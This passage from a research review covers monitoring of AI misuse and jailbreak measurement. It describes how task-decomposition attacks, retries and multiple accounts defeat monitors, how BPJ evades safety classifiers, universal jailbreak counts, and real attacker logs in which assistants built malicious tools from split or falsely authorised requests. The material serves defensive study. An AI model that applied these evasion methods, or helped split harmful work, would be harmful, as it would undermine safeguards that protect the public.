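A monitor can also work within a single conversation, without knowing who the user is. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced a sequential monitor of this kind, along with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. As each message arrives, a language model examines the conversation so far and estimates the probability that it has a harmful goal.

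In the most recent comparison, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm into full conversations with an AI agent, including simulated tool use. They added versions of the harmful tasks with harmless steps mixed in, and a separate set of prompt injection attacks, for about 6,200 conversations in all.

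Their benchmark measures whether and when a monitor first raises a flag. Each harmful conversation has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. The table gives results for decomposition attacks with Gemma 4 26B as the monitoring model. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
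|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action, without the history | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, with the history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model selects from the history | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| All user and tool messages (DecomposedHarm monitor) | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |

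The history clearly helps, but the monitor without it still caught 78% of attacks, far more than one would expect from the argument about stateless monitors. These tasks are probably easier to detect than BSD's subquestions because the agent has to act as well as answer. In one example, the agent sends a phishing email and later forwards the stolen passwords, and either action looks suspicious on its own.

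Most flags outside the window came too early, often during preparation. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent before it has done anything harmful. But an early flag still stops an attack, and only one of 21 sampled early flags came before any harmful content appeared. If a service's main goal is to prevent misuse, the share of attacks flagged matters more than the timing score.

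With most monitoring models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, although a service might want to know about the user's attempt.

A 10% false-alarm rate is too high for a large public service. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, a monitor with these rates would flag about 94 attacks and 100,000 harmless conversations in every million. The results also come from synthetic conversations written by a single Gemma model, and Pramod and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether the monitor is robust to an attacker who tries to avoid it.

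TurnGate also works within one conversation, but it uses the reply that the target model is about to give as well. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), it blocks at the earliest turn that would enable harm. For the owner's questions about the party, that would be the third answer. Like other checks on replies, this either delays the answer or lets the user see the start of it, which the service can't take back. Pramod and colleagues didn't include TurnGate in their comparison.

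### Monitoring all traffic

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time cannot see all the subquestions together when they arrive in separate conversations. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, therefore assume that the service has no reliable information about who sent a query and has only the text of all its traffic.

Ordinary text similarity isn't enough to group such queries. A question about nuts in the lemon cake and one about baking times for a larger tin have little in common, though both help to reconstruct the recipe. TwinGate trains an encoder, a small model that produces embeddings, to place fragments of the same malicious task close together. This could also group queries from innocent people who ask about related subjects, so TwinGate uses a second encoder, left unchanged by the training, as a check. When a new query matches earlier ones closely enough, the decision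 made about them can be applied to it too.

The data used to train and test TwinGate contain 3.62 million instructions, with 8,681 malicious tasks. The test used only tasks absent from training, and TwinGate detected more than 76% of the malicious ones with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 18% of the time. Each encoder runs once per query while the target model processes the prompt, so users notice hardly any delay.

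TwinGate's false-positive rate may be higher in practice than in this test. Sun and colleagues took the harmless queries from general instruction datasets, after removing anything that looked unsafe, and the malicious tasks from safety benchmarks. The test therefore shows that TwinGate rarely flags people asking about unrelated topics, but it is weaker evidence of how often TwinGate flags people who innocently ask for the same information as an attacker.

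Brown and colleagues tested the cross-account monitor on cyberattacks divided among several AI agents on separate accounts. A standard monitor caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. When the researchers hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, the cross-account monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor did. This advantage shrank as the proportion of harmless traffic grew, and a real service would have a much higher proportion. During two months of testing by people with full access to the cross-account monitor, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused similar prompts across accounts.

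The figures below come from different tests, so they describe each monitor but can't rank them.

| Monitor | What it groups | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSD buffer | One user's most suspicious queries | 90% of harmful users, at the setting described above | 87% of flags | One classifier call per query |
| DecomposedHarm monitor | One conversation | 94% of attacks | Up to 10% of harmless conversations | One language-model call per incoming message |
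| Cross-account monitor | Similar queries from all accounts | About 30% earlier than a standard monitor | Varies with the setting | A noticeable delay for about 1% of queries |
| TwinGate | All queries, without account data | Over 76% of malicious tasks | Under 0.2% | One pass through each of two encoders |

### When the service can't tell who receives the answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026 and led by the same researcher as TwinGate, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about monitoring without reliable identities. It analyses the best that a monitor could do if it stored every query and could identify exactly which piece of which harmful task each one would supply.

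Even this monitor cannot distinguish the owner using three accounts to ask the three questions about the back room from three customers who have never met, if the text, timing and account details are the same. Any monitor has to make the same decisions in both cases, yet only the owner learns the date of the party. Checking the draft replies doesn't help, because those are the same too. The paper proves that nothing the service computes from the queries can reveal who will combine the answers.

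The monitor can therefore stop attacks only by blocking some ordinary queries too. Suppose a harmful task needs four answers, and the monitor blocks each query with an independent probability of 1%. The attacker gets all four with probability

0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961

so the monitor stops only about 3.9% of tasks. To stop half of them, it would have to block about 16% of these queries, including those from ordinary users.

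The monitor can do slightly better by choosing which piece to block. If the four pieces are equally common, it can block 4% of the queries for one piece and none for the others, which still averages 1% and stops 4% of tasks. The paper shows that the lowest possible attack success rate, when the attacker has one attempt at each piece, is

1 − B/D

or zero if B is larger than D. B is the number of ordinary queries that the service is willing to block, and D is the number that it would have to block to stop every task. The benchmark has 91 tasks with 365 pieces. With one ordinary query for each piece, stopping every task would mean blocking 91 of the 365, or about 25%. A piece that ordinary users seldom ask for makes protection cheaper, because blocking it affects few of them.

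Retries remove most of the remaining protection. If the service answers piece i with probability rᵢ on each independent attempt, and the attacker gets R attempts at each piece, the chance of collecting them all is

the product over all pieces of 1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ

In the four-piece example, a second attempt at each piece reduces the share of tasks stopped from 3.9% to 0.04%. With enough attempts, the attacker almost always succeeds unless the service blocks at least one necessary piece every time. That would also block every ordinary user who asks for that piece.

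A monitor can be stricter with unfamiliar accounts if the ordinary users who want a particular piece have established, recognisable ones. In the paper's calculations, this stopped every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching ordinary queries. When ordinary users also appeared under new accounts, the same protection meant blocking 17.5%. Even when ordinary users had established accounts, retries let attacks through. With a 1% limit on blocked ordinary queries, the attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

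### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The researchers tested how existing methods compare with these limits. They began with 500 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks and kept a task only if two commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and a guarded model gave working answers to all its parts. The main set contains the 91 tasks for which every part had at least ten matched harmless requests, which ask for the same function in an innocent context. Each of the 11,393 harmless requests produced code that passed the same tests as the attacker's code.

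They then compared ten policies, aiming to block no more than 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives the results on held-out tasks with one attempt per part. Several methods are adaptations, because the originals used information this test didn't provide.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
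| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier, current request only | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, current request only | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross-account monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DecomposedHarm monitor | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Language model with earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Language model with a record of the parts requested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
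| Matching to known parts, with a record of those supplied | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each request's part | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |

Of the methods that stayed within both limits, the DecomposedHarm monitor did best, but it stopped only 2.4% of tasks. Randomly blocking each of a task's four requests at the monitor's rate of 0.64% would stop about 2.5%, so the monitor was not measurably better than chance at picking out the attacker's requests. The last row shows that understanding the requests perfectly isn't enough. The policy in that row treated all traffic as coming from one person, so it stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, attacks through new accounts always succeeded. A hypothetical monitor given the recipient of each answer could stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

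TwinGate's result is surprising given its performance in its own test. When only the 1% limit on matched requests was applied, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The researchers used the public version without retraining it, and that version cut off part of the text, which may have put TwinGate at a disadvantage.

Retries also defeated methods that had worked in an easier test. Without retries, attacks in that test succeeded an average of 8.8% of the time against the word-pattern classifier and never against matching to known parts. With one retry, both averages rose to about 99%. On new families of tasks with many matched requests, every method within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and 100% within two attempts.

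Attack success depends heavily on the number of matched requests, though. With only one for each of the attacker's requests, attack success against the DecomposedHarm monitor was 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. The researchers generated the matched requests with language models, so their number doesn't show how often real people ask for these functions. The main set also excludes tasks for which they couldn't generate enough matched requests. If a real task has a part that almost nobody else wants, a service may be able to block that part without affecting many people.

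The results therefore don't contradict the successes of TwinGate and the cross-account monitor on their own data. Brown and colleagues' method relies on subtle features that the parts of an attack inherit from its goal, whereas the August study deliberately removes any such difference between the attacker's requests and ordinary ones. How well monitoring works in practice depends partly on which of these two cases real traffic resembles more, and public collections of conversations don't show who combines answers.

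### Identity, authorisation and control over answers

Better analysis of the queries can't supply the missing fact, so the August study considers other evidence and limits on attackers. One option is identity verification. If the bakery required customers to prove who they were before asking about the back room, it could group the owner's questions correctly. The BSD study suggests that AI companies could borrow from the identity checks that banks have to make, and notes that opening and maintaining several accounts already takes money and effort. Payment requirements and limits on repeated attempts increase the money or effort needed for each new identity or retry.

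Identity verification excludes people who lack the right documents or can't pay, and some people may have good reasons to ask sensitive questions anonymously. It also lets the company connect a person's name to everything they have asked. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as surveillance of users, and linking it to verified identities makes a false alarm more serious for the user. The August study mentions privacy-preserving credentials as a possible compromise. These could let a service enforce limits on each person without learning who they are.

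Scoped authorisation limits certain capabilities to people approved for a particular purpose. The bakery could let only its events staff search the calendar, and customers would ask the staff about one date at a time. Fewer people can then collect the pieces, and the service has a reason to treat two identical requests differently. But someone has to decide who qualifies, and a student or independent researcher may find it harder to get approval than an employee of a large company. Applicants also have to disclose what they are working on.

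A service can also control how people use its answers. It could run code in a restricted environment instead of handing it over, or limit which tools an agent can use. The bakery's bot could accept a booking request and have a person confirm it later, without revealing which days are free. Ordinary users then lose some freedom to take answers away and adapt them, and the service has to see more of what they do with them. These controls work best for code and tools, because a service can't control a factual answer once someone has read it.

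## What reported success rates measure

GCG jailbroke Vicuna on 99% of requests in 2023, DrAttack had an 80% success rate on GPT-4, and improved decomposition answered 51% of the BSD questions with GPT-5's help. These figures can't be used to rank the three attacks, because each comes from a different combination of judge, requests, number of tries, target model and safeguards. Changing any one of these can affect the success rate more than changing the attack.

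### The judge

A judge that searches for refusal phrases can mistake a failed attack for a success, or a success for a refusal. Suppose the bakery's bot replies "Sure, here is the recipe for the house lemon cake" and then explains how to boil an egg. The phrase search would count this as a success, but a person who read the whole reply wouldn't. The search would count a refusal if the bot said it couldn't share the recipe, then listed every ingredient and quantity so that the customer could "recognise a copy".

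In practice, phrase matching can both overcount and undercount successful attacks. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) compared phrase matching with a model judge on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4, and found that phrase matching gave higher success rates. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of Anthropic models, found examples of the opposite error. Franco read a small sample of replies that every judge model had classified as harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational note before supplying what the attacker wanted.

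Model judges also disagree. Franco used HackAgent, his laboratory's open-source attack software, to try 7,826 harmful requests on three models. One model scored the replies during each attack, and a panel of five models from different developers then rechecked every apparent success. The panel confirmed 94% of the apparent successes in one set of attacks and 16% in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20% of the apparent successes as harmful, while the other four judges each classified between 58% and 67% as harmful.

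The table combines two attacks. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several prompts, keeps the most promising ones and refines them using the target's replies. Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP) rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and uses no feedback.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
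| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the rule Franco chose) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest success rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 has the highest if one judge is enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three must agree. Requiring all five to agree is mostly the same as requiring Gemini's vote. The panel judges only the replies that the first model flagged, so it can remove false successes but can't add successes that model missed.

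Researchers can check judge models against human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which describes the tests behind a ranking by the non-profit FAR.AI, compares its automated judge with human labels on 600 replies. The two agreed on 89%. The judge counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A team using this judge would therefore tend to report a lower success rate than a team that had people label the same replies.

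### The requests

Many standard requests are too easy to be a good test of an attack. Brown and colleagues, who built the BSD questions, used a simple jailbreak template on the chemical, biological and cybercrime requests in HarmBench, and most of the models they tried, including weak ones, scored above 80%. An attacker who can get such answers from a weak model doesn't need to jailbreak a strong one.

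Across ten models that seldom refuse, the correlation between scores and general biology ability was 0.94 for BSD and 0.11 for the WMDP biology questions, where 1 would mean the rankings matched perfectly. A successful attack on BSD is therefore better evidence than one on WMDP that the attacker has gained access to a capable model.

An average over many topics also depends on how many requests come from each. Franco's set has 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 requests in each. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts at psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1. On phishing and ransomware, they succeeded on 26.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and none against Fable 5.1. On cybersecurity as a whole, they succeeded on 9.24% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 had the higher rate across all topics.

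The wording of a request can make it look more dangerous than it is. "How do I bake a lemon cake to drive the bakery out of business?" states a hostile purpose, but answering it takes only an ordinary cake recipe. Timm and colleagues worked with experts to exclude such requests from half of their 360 test items, leaving technical questions whose content is itself dangerous. The other half state the harmful purpose openly. An attack had to work on both halves to count as universal.

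### The model version and its safeguards

A minor release can make a success rate out of date. In Franco's tests, the rate for Fable 5.1 was three times as high as for Fable 5. FAR.AI's tests found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the numbers in the other four areas were comparable or higher on Grok 4.5.

Some of the change between the two Fable models may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer Qwen model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. He argues that this can't explain much, partly because he says the gap under TAP disappeared once he excluded blank replies. His figures for that comparison are 9.7% and 12.1%, so the gap shrank but didn't disappear. He treats the direction of the change as more reliable than its size, which seems right.

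Blank replies matter because a judge can never call them harmful. Fable 5 gave blank replies in 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8.

| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

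Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP came almost entirely from blank replies, but its advantage under PAP remains when those are excluded. For a company, a blank reply is a failed attack, so the success rate over all attempts describes the service. A researcher who wants to know how well refusal training works would prefer the rate that excludes blank replies, because they don't show what the model would have written.

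Safeguards outside the model also make reported success rates harder to interpret. Franco used a hosted service and notes that his tests leave out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a company might use. Timm and colleagues tested models through each developer's own API, with whatever protection the developer had in place. They also set the models to reason at length, because this usually makes jailbreaks harder.

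### The choice of attack

A model can resist one attack almost perfectly and fail against another. *aiXamine* (2026), an automated test suite, scores robustness out of 100. Grok 4.1 scored 99.1 against direct jailbreaks but 38 against PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to refusals. The model's overall score of 78 is an average, so it doesn't show this difference.

Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 against PAIR on the same test, higher than any of the commercial models. But GCG usually succeeded against the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B when it answered without reasoning. The difference in size rules out a direct comparison, but a good score against a black-box attack such as PAIR doesn't guarantee that a model will resist an attacker who has its weights.

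Adding turns to the conversation can also change how models rank. Cisco tested 15 models and found success rates of 2% to 65% with single messages and 8% to 88% over several turns. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points, while those for three Amazon Nova models fell.

### The number of attempts

If each independent try has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

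1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model resists 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance. A test that reports an average of 2% could describe very different sets of requests:

| Requests in the test | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 64% |
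| One in five has a 10% chance, the rest none | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One in fifty always works, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

LIAR's results on Llama-2 resemble the last row. Attackers and defenders can't infer the success rate over 50 tries from a single-try rate, so researchers have to measure it.

Papers also count attempts differently. Franco's tables count a whole TAP search as one attempt, although it can run for three rounds with several prompts in each, while a PAP attempt is a single prompt. Just over half of the successful TAP searches against the two Fable models needed only the first round.

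Equal budgets don't always make a comparison fair. Brown and colleagues gave every attack on BSD twelve calls, which are enough for a useful set of subquestions but too few for much of a random search. The random-search attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, the one closest to an adversarial suffix, scored highest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did no better than a direct request on GPT-5. The GPT-5 result is therefore weak evidence about what a suffix could do with thousands of tries.

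### How success grows with more attempts

To predict the result of many attempts from a test with few, researchers have to know how the failure rate falls as the number of attempts k increases. The failure rate is the share of requests that produce no harmful reply in k attempts. If P is the probability that a single reply to a given request is safe, all k replies are safe with probability Pᵏ. The failure rate is the average of Pᵏ over all requests.

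Halder and colleagues report two patterns, which a single formula covers:

failure rate ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model, the requests and the attack. When μ is 0, failures fall polynomially with the number of tries. If ν is 1, for example, ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many failures. When μ is above 0, the last term eventually dominates and failures fall exponentially, so each extra try removes a fixed share of the remaining failures.

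The value of μ depends on the most resistant requests. If P comes arbitrarily close to 1 for some of them, a few will resist almost any number of tries, and μ is 0. If the attack lowers P to 0.9 or less for every request, none has more than a 0.5% chance of resisting 50 tries. Halder and colleagues estimated a maximum P of about 0.9 for Llama-3.2-3B under GCG. For a stronger OpenAI model, the decline stayed polynomial even under attack. They call the change from polynomial to exponential decline a crossover, and report similar trends with GCG and AutoDAN on open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

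One proposed explanation for the crossover uses a model from the physics of magnetic materials, in which the adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls towards unsafe replies. A weak field gives polynomial decline and a strong one gives exponential decline. This shows that one mechanism could produce both patterns, but not that language models work this way.

Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns in *Escaping Alignment*. He studied best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many random changes to a refused prompt and samples replies to each version. He argues that the failure rate doesn't follow a fixed power of k, because ν slowly increases with the number of tries. He also argues that the reported crossover is to be expected with a small set of requests.

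A small set of requests can mislead because it may not include very hard ones. Suppose that an attack has a 1% chance of success per try on the hardest request in a set of 100. The chance that 1,000 tries on that request all fail is only about 0.004%, so the failure rate for the whole set is almost zero by then. A set of 10,000 might include a request with a 0.01% chance of success per try, and 1,000 tries on it would all fail about 90% of the time. The sudden decline in the small set's failure rate would then reflect which requests the researchers happened to include.

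Biroli's alternative has five adjustable numbers. It assumes that each request has a baseline resistance and that each random change to the prompt adds an obstacle of random size. He fitted it to tests on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 changes per request, and predicted the results for 10,000 changes. The predictions held under two judges and on requests he had left out of the fitting.

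This is good evidence for the attack he studied, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Most of his experiments added noise to the embeddings, which a chatbot user can't do, although a version that altered characters behaved similarly. He says his model doesn't describe GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR, and Halder and colleagues observed their crossover with GCG and AutoDAN prompts. Repeating their tests with a much larger set of requests would help, because if the crossover comes from a small dataset, it should appear later as the dataset grows.

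The answer greatly affects forecasts. Suppose 10% of requests still fail after 100 tries and ν is 0.5. The polynomial formula predicts that 1% will still fail after 10,000 tries. If μ is 0.001, which would be hard to detect in the first 100 tries, the prediction falls to about 0.00005%.

### Whether a successful reply is useful

A reply can satisfy a careful judge and still be wrong. Many jailbreaks put the request in code or surround it with elaborate instructions, which can make the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax, and Nikolić and colleagues drew attention to it in 2025. If the bakery's bot normally gets 80% of baking questions right but only 60% when they are in code, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy. A large loss would mean that success rates exaggerate the danger.

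In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology. On average, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible. The earlier concern was therefore reasonable for weaker models, but it doesn't apply to the best ones.

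Much of the difference comes from codes, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use. In a sample of conversations, Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The loss was also greater on questions that need more reasoning, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 12.0% on WMDP biology.

These figures come from short questions. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues chose the best of ten ways of asking them, which imitates a skilled attacker but may understate the loss for less skilled ones. In a preliminary test on a longer task for an AI agent, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, so the loss may still be substantial for complicated work.

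GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any of the models. This is expected, because the question's wording stays intact and the model has nothing to decode. The result doesn't show that the suffixes still jailbreak these models, because the models answer the benchmark questions without a jailbreak, and a suffix with no effect would also leave the answers unchanged.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an attack related to adversarial suffixes, uses only black-box access to optimise a string that goes before the question until a safety classifier lets the message through. Zhu and colleagues tested it on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, using only 25 harmful prompts to measure evasion. BPJ got 92% to 100% of the exchanges past the classifier, with less than 5% loss of accuracy. The best competing attack evaded the classifier at most 84% of the time and lost 10% to 14%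 of accuracy. Strings that were more effective at evading the classifier didn't make the answers worse.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a system is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make the model's answers worse. Task decomposition avoids this drop in quality, though the attacker can still lose accuracy when combining the answers.

### Who ran the recent tests, and with which attacks

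Most of the widely reported figures from 2026 don't measure suffixes or request splitting at all.

| Test | Who ran it | Attacks | Suffix or splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI leaderboard | A non-profit, on four developers' models | Combinations of fixed techniques | Neither |
| Franco, TAP and PAP | The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, on Anthropic models | Tree search and persuasion | Neither |
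| Franco, fixed disguises | The same institute | Six disguises, including payload splitting | Splitting is one of the six |
| Zhu and colleagues | Anthropic, on its own models | 28 jailbreaks and BPJ | Includes GCG suffixes and an optimised prefix |
| Gray Swan tracker | A security company, on many developers' models | Prompt injection | Neither |

Gray Swan (2026) launched its tracker on 1 December. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Stating the number of attacks makes these figures easier to interpret, but they measure the success of prompt injection, not of harmful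 requests from a user.

### FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include role-play, unfinished documents for the model to complete, false claims of authority and text encodings. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The prompts in each attack stayed the same whatever the model replied.

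FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Davies instead uses the term for a jailbreak that lets someone carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
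|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The number of universal attacks FAR.AI found, 448 on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depends on how many attacks it tried. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert attacks were universal, so a larger expert set would probably have raised the total without any change to the model. The difference between the models is still clear because all four faced the same attacks.

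The costs are estimates for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $58 reported for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of finding an attack that works in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from the model in every area, but the technical report doesn't support this. Most of the attacks found at random worked in only one area, and none of the expert attacks was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

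The judge's errors may have lowered the counts. If it missed 23.6% of successful replies to every attack, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall below the threshold. In biology, the judge missed 33%, so at that rate even an attack that always worked would score 67%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the strongest attacks may produce answers that are easier to recognise, and the same method found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3.

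The judge's verdict also doesn't show whether a reply gives an attacker anything new. The judge checks replies against lists of harmful details that the researchers extracted from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so a reply can count as a success even if it contains only what the attacker could have got from DeepSeek.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that these models resist common fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out GCG, BPJ and other attacks that search for a prompt against a live target, because running them on so many requests would take too much computation. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an AI Frontiers article co-written by a researcher on the FAR.AI project, reports that someone has since used what appears to have been a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

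### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A success rate treats every successful reply alike. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft system for rating how much a jailbreak matters. It covers only cybersecurity. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its purpose as giving developers a common measure and helping them decide which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* gives the four components, each scored from 0 to 3:

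| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing models or tools | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
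| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. It is measured against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as other models improve. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

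Anthropic had proposed a very similar system in July, with five levels from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak that offers no capability gain gets the lowest level without further scoring. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level that reviewers can raise but not lower. Capability gain depends on what other tools can already do, which Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same result today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

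Anthropic's draft also lowers the capability score if a jailbreak produces many outputs and the attacker needs expertise to identify the few that work. This captures part of what the jailbreak tax measures and a success rate does not.

A universal suffix posted online would be easy to discover and use, and might have a wide scope, but its capability gain would be zero if it only got the bakery's bot to reveal a recipe already in a published cookbook. The same reasoning applies to task decomposition, because GPT-5's answers to the BSD questions helped an attacker with a small model a lot but didn't help one with Qwen3-235B.

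## Task splitting in recorded misuse

Task decomposition appears in both main sources of evidence about what attackers actually do, the files they leave behind and AI companies' reports on banned accounts. Attackers often combine it with a false claim about what the work is for. Laboratory tests instead measure what an attack can do when researchers choose the requests and count the attempts.

### Logs left by careless attackers

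Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, which let a model write and run code, save logs of the user's prompts on their computer. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses logs from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini to write malicious software, run scams and search for vulnerabilities. The attackers had exposed these logs online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

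Some attackers split risky work across several sessions and files, building a project one component at a time so that no single part triggered a refusal. Axios reports that others opened a new session partway through a task, which normally leaves the model without the earlier messages.

The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer networks without human involvement. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, with 15 playbooks for different stages. No agent had the whole objective, and the instructions used neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. It reports that the operators compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

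Attackers usually just claimed to have permission. They said they owned the system they were attacking, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report security flaws). Press coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, has exaggerated how much they relied on splitting. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate evasion techniques. It didn't count how many attackers used each method, so any ranking of the methods is rough.

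A few attackers wrote the claim of permission into a file that the assistant loads in every session. This would be especially useful to someone who splits work across many sessions, because they would otherwise have to repeat the claim in each one.

Cisco Talos concludes that the models' safeguards gave little protection, though its own cases are more mixed. Models sometimes asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. But one attacker got help with a tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying it was for testing a home network. The model began to object as the attacker asked for changes and the real use became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

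### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

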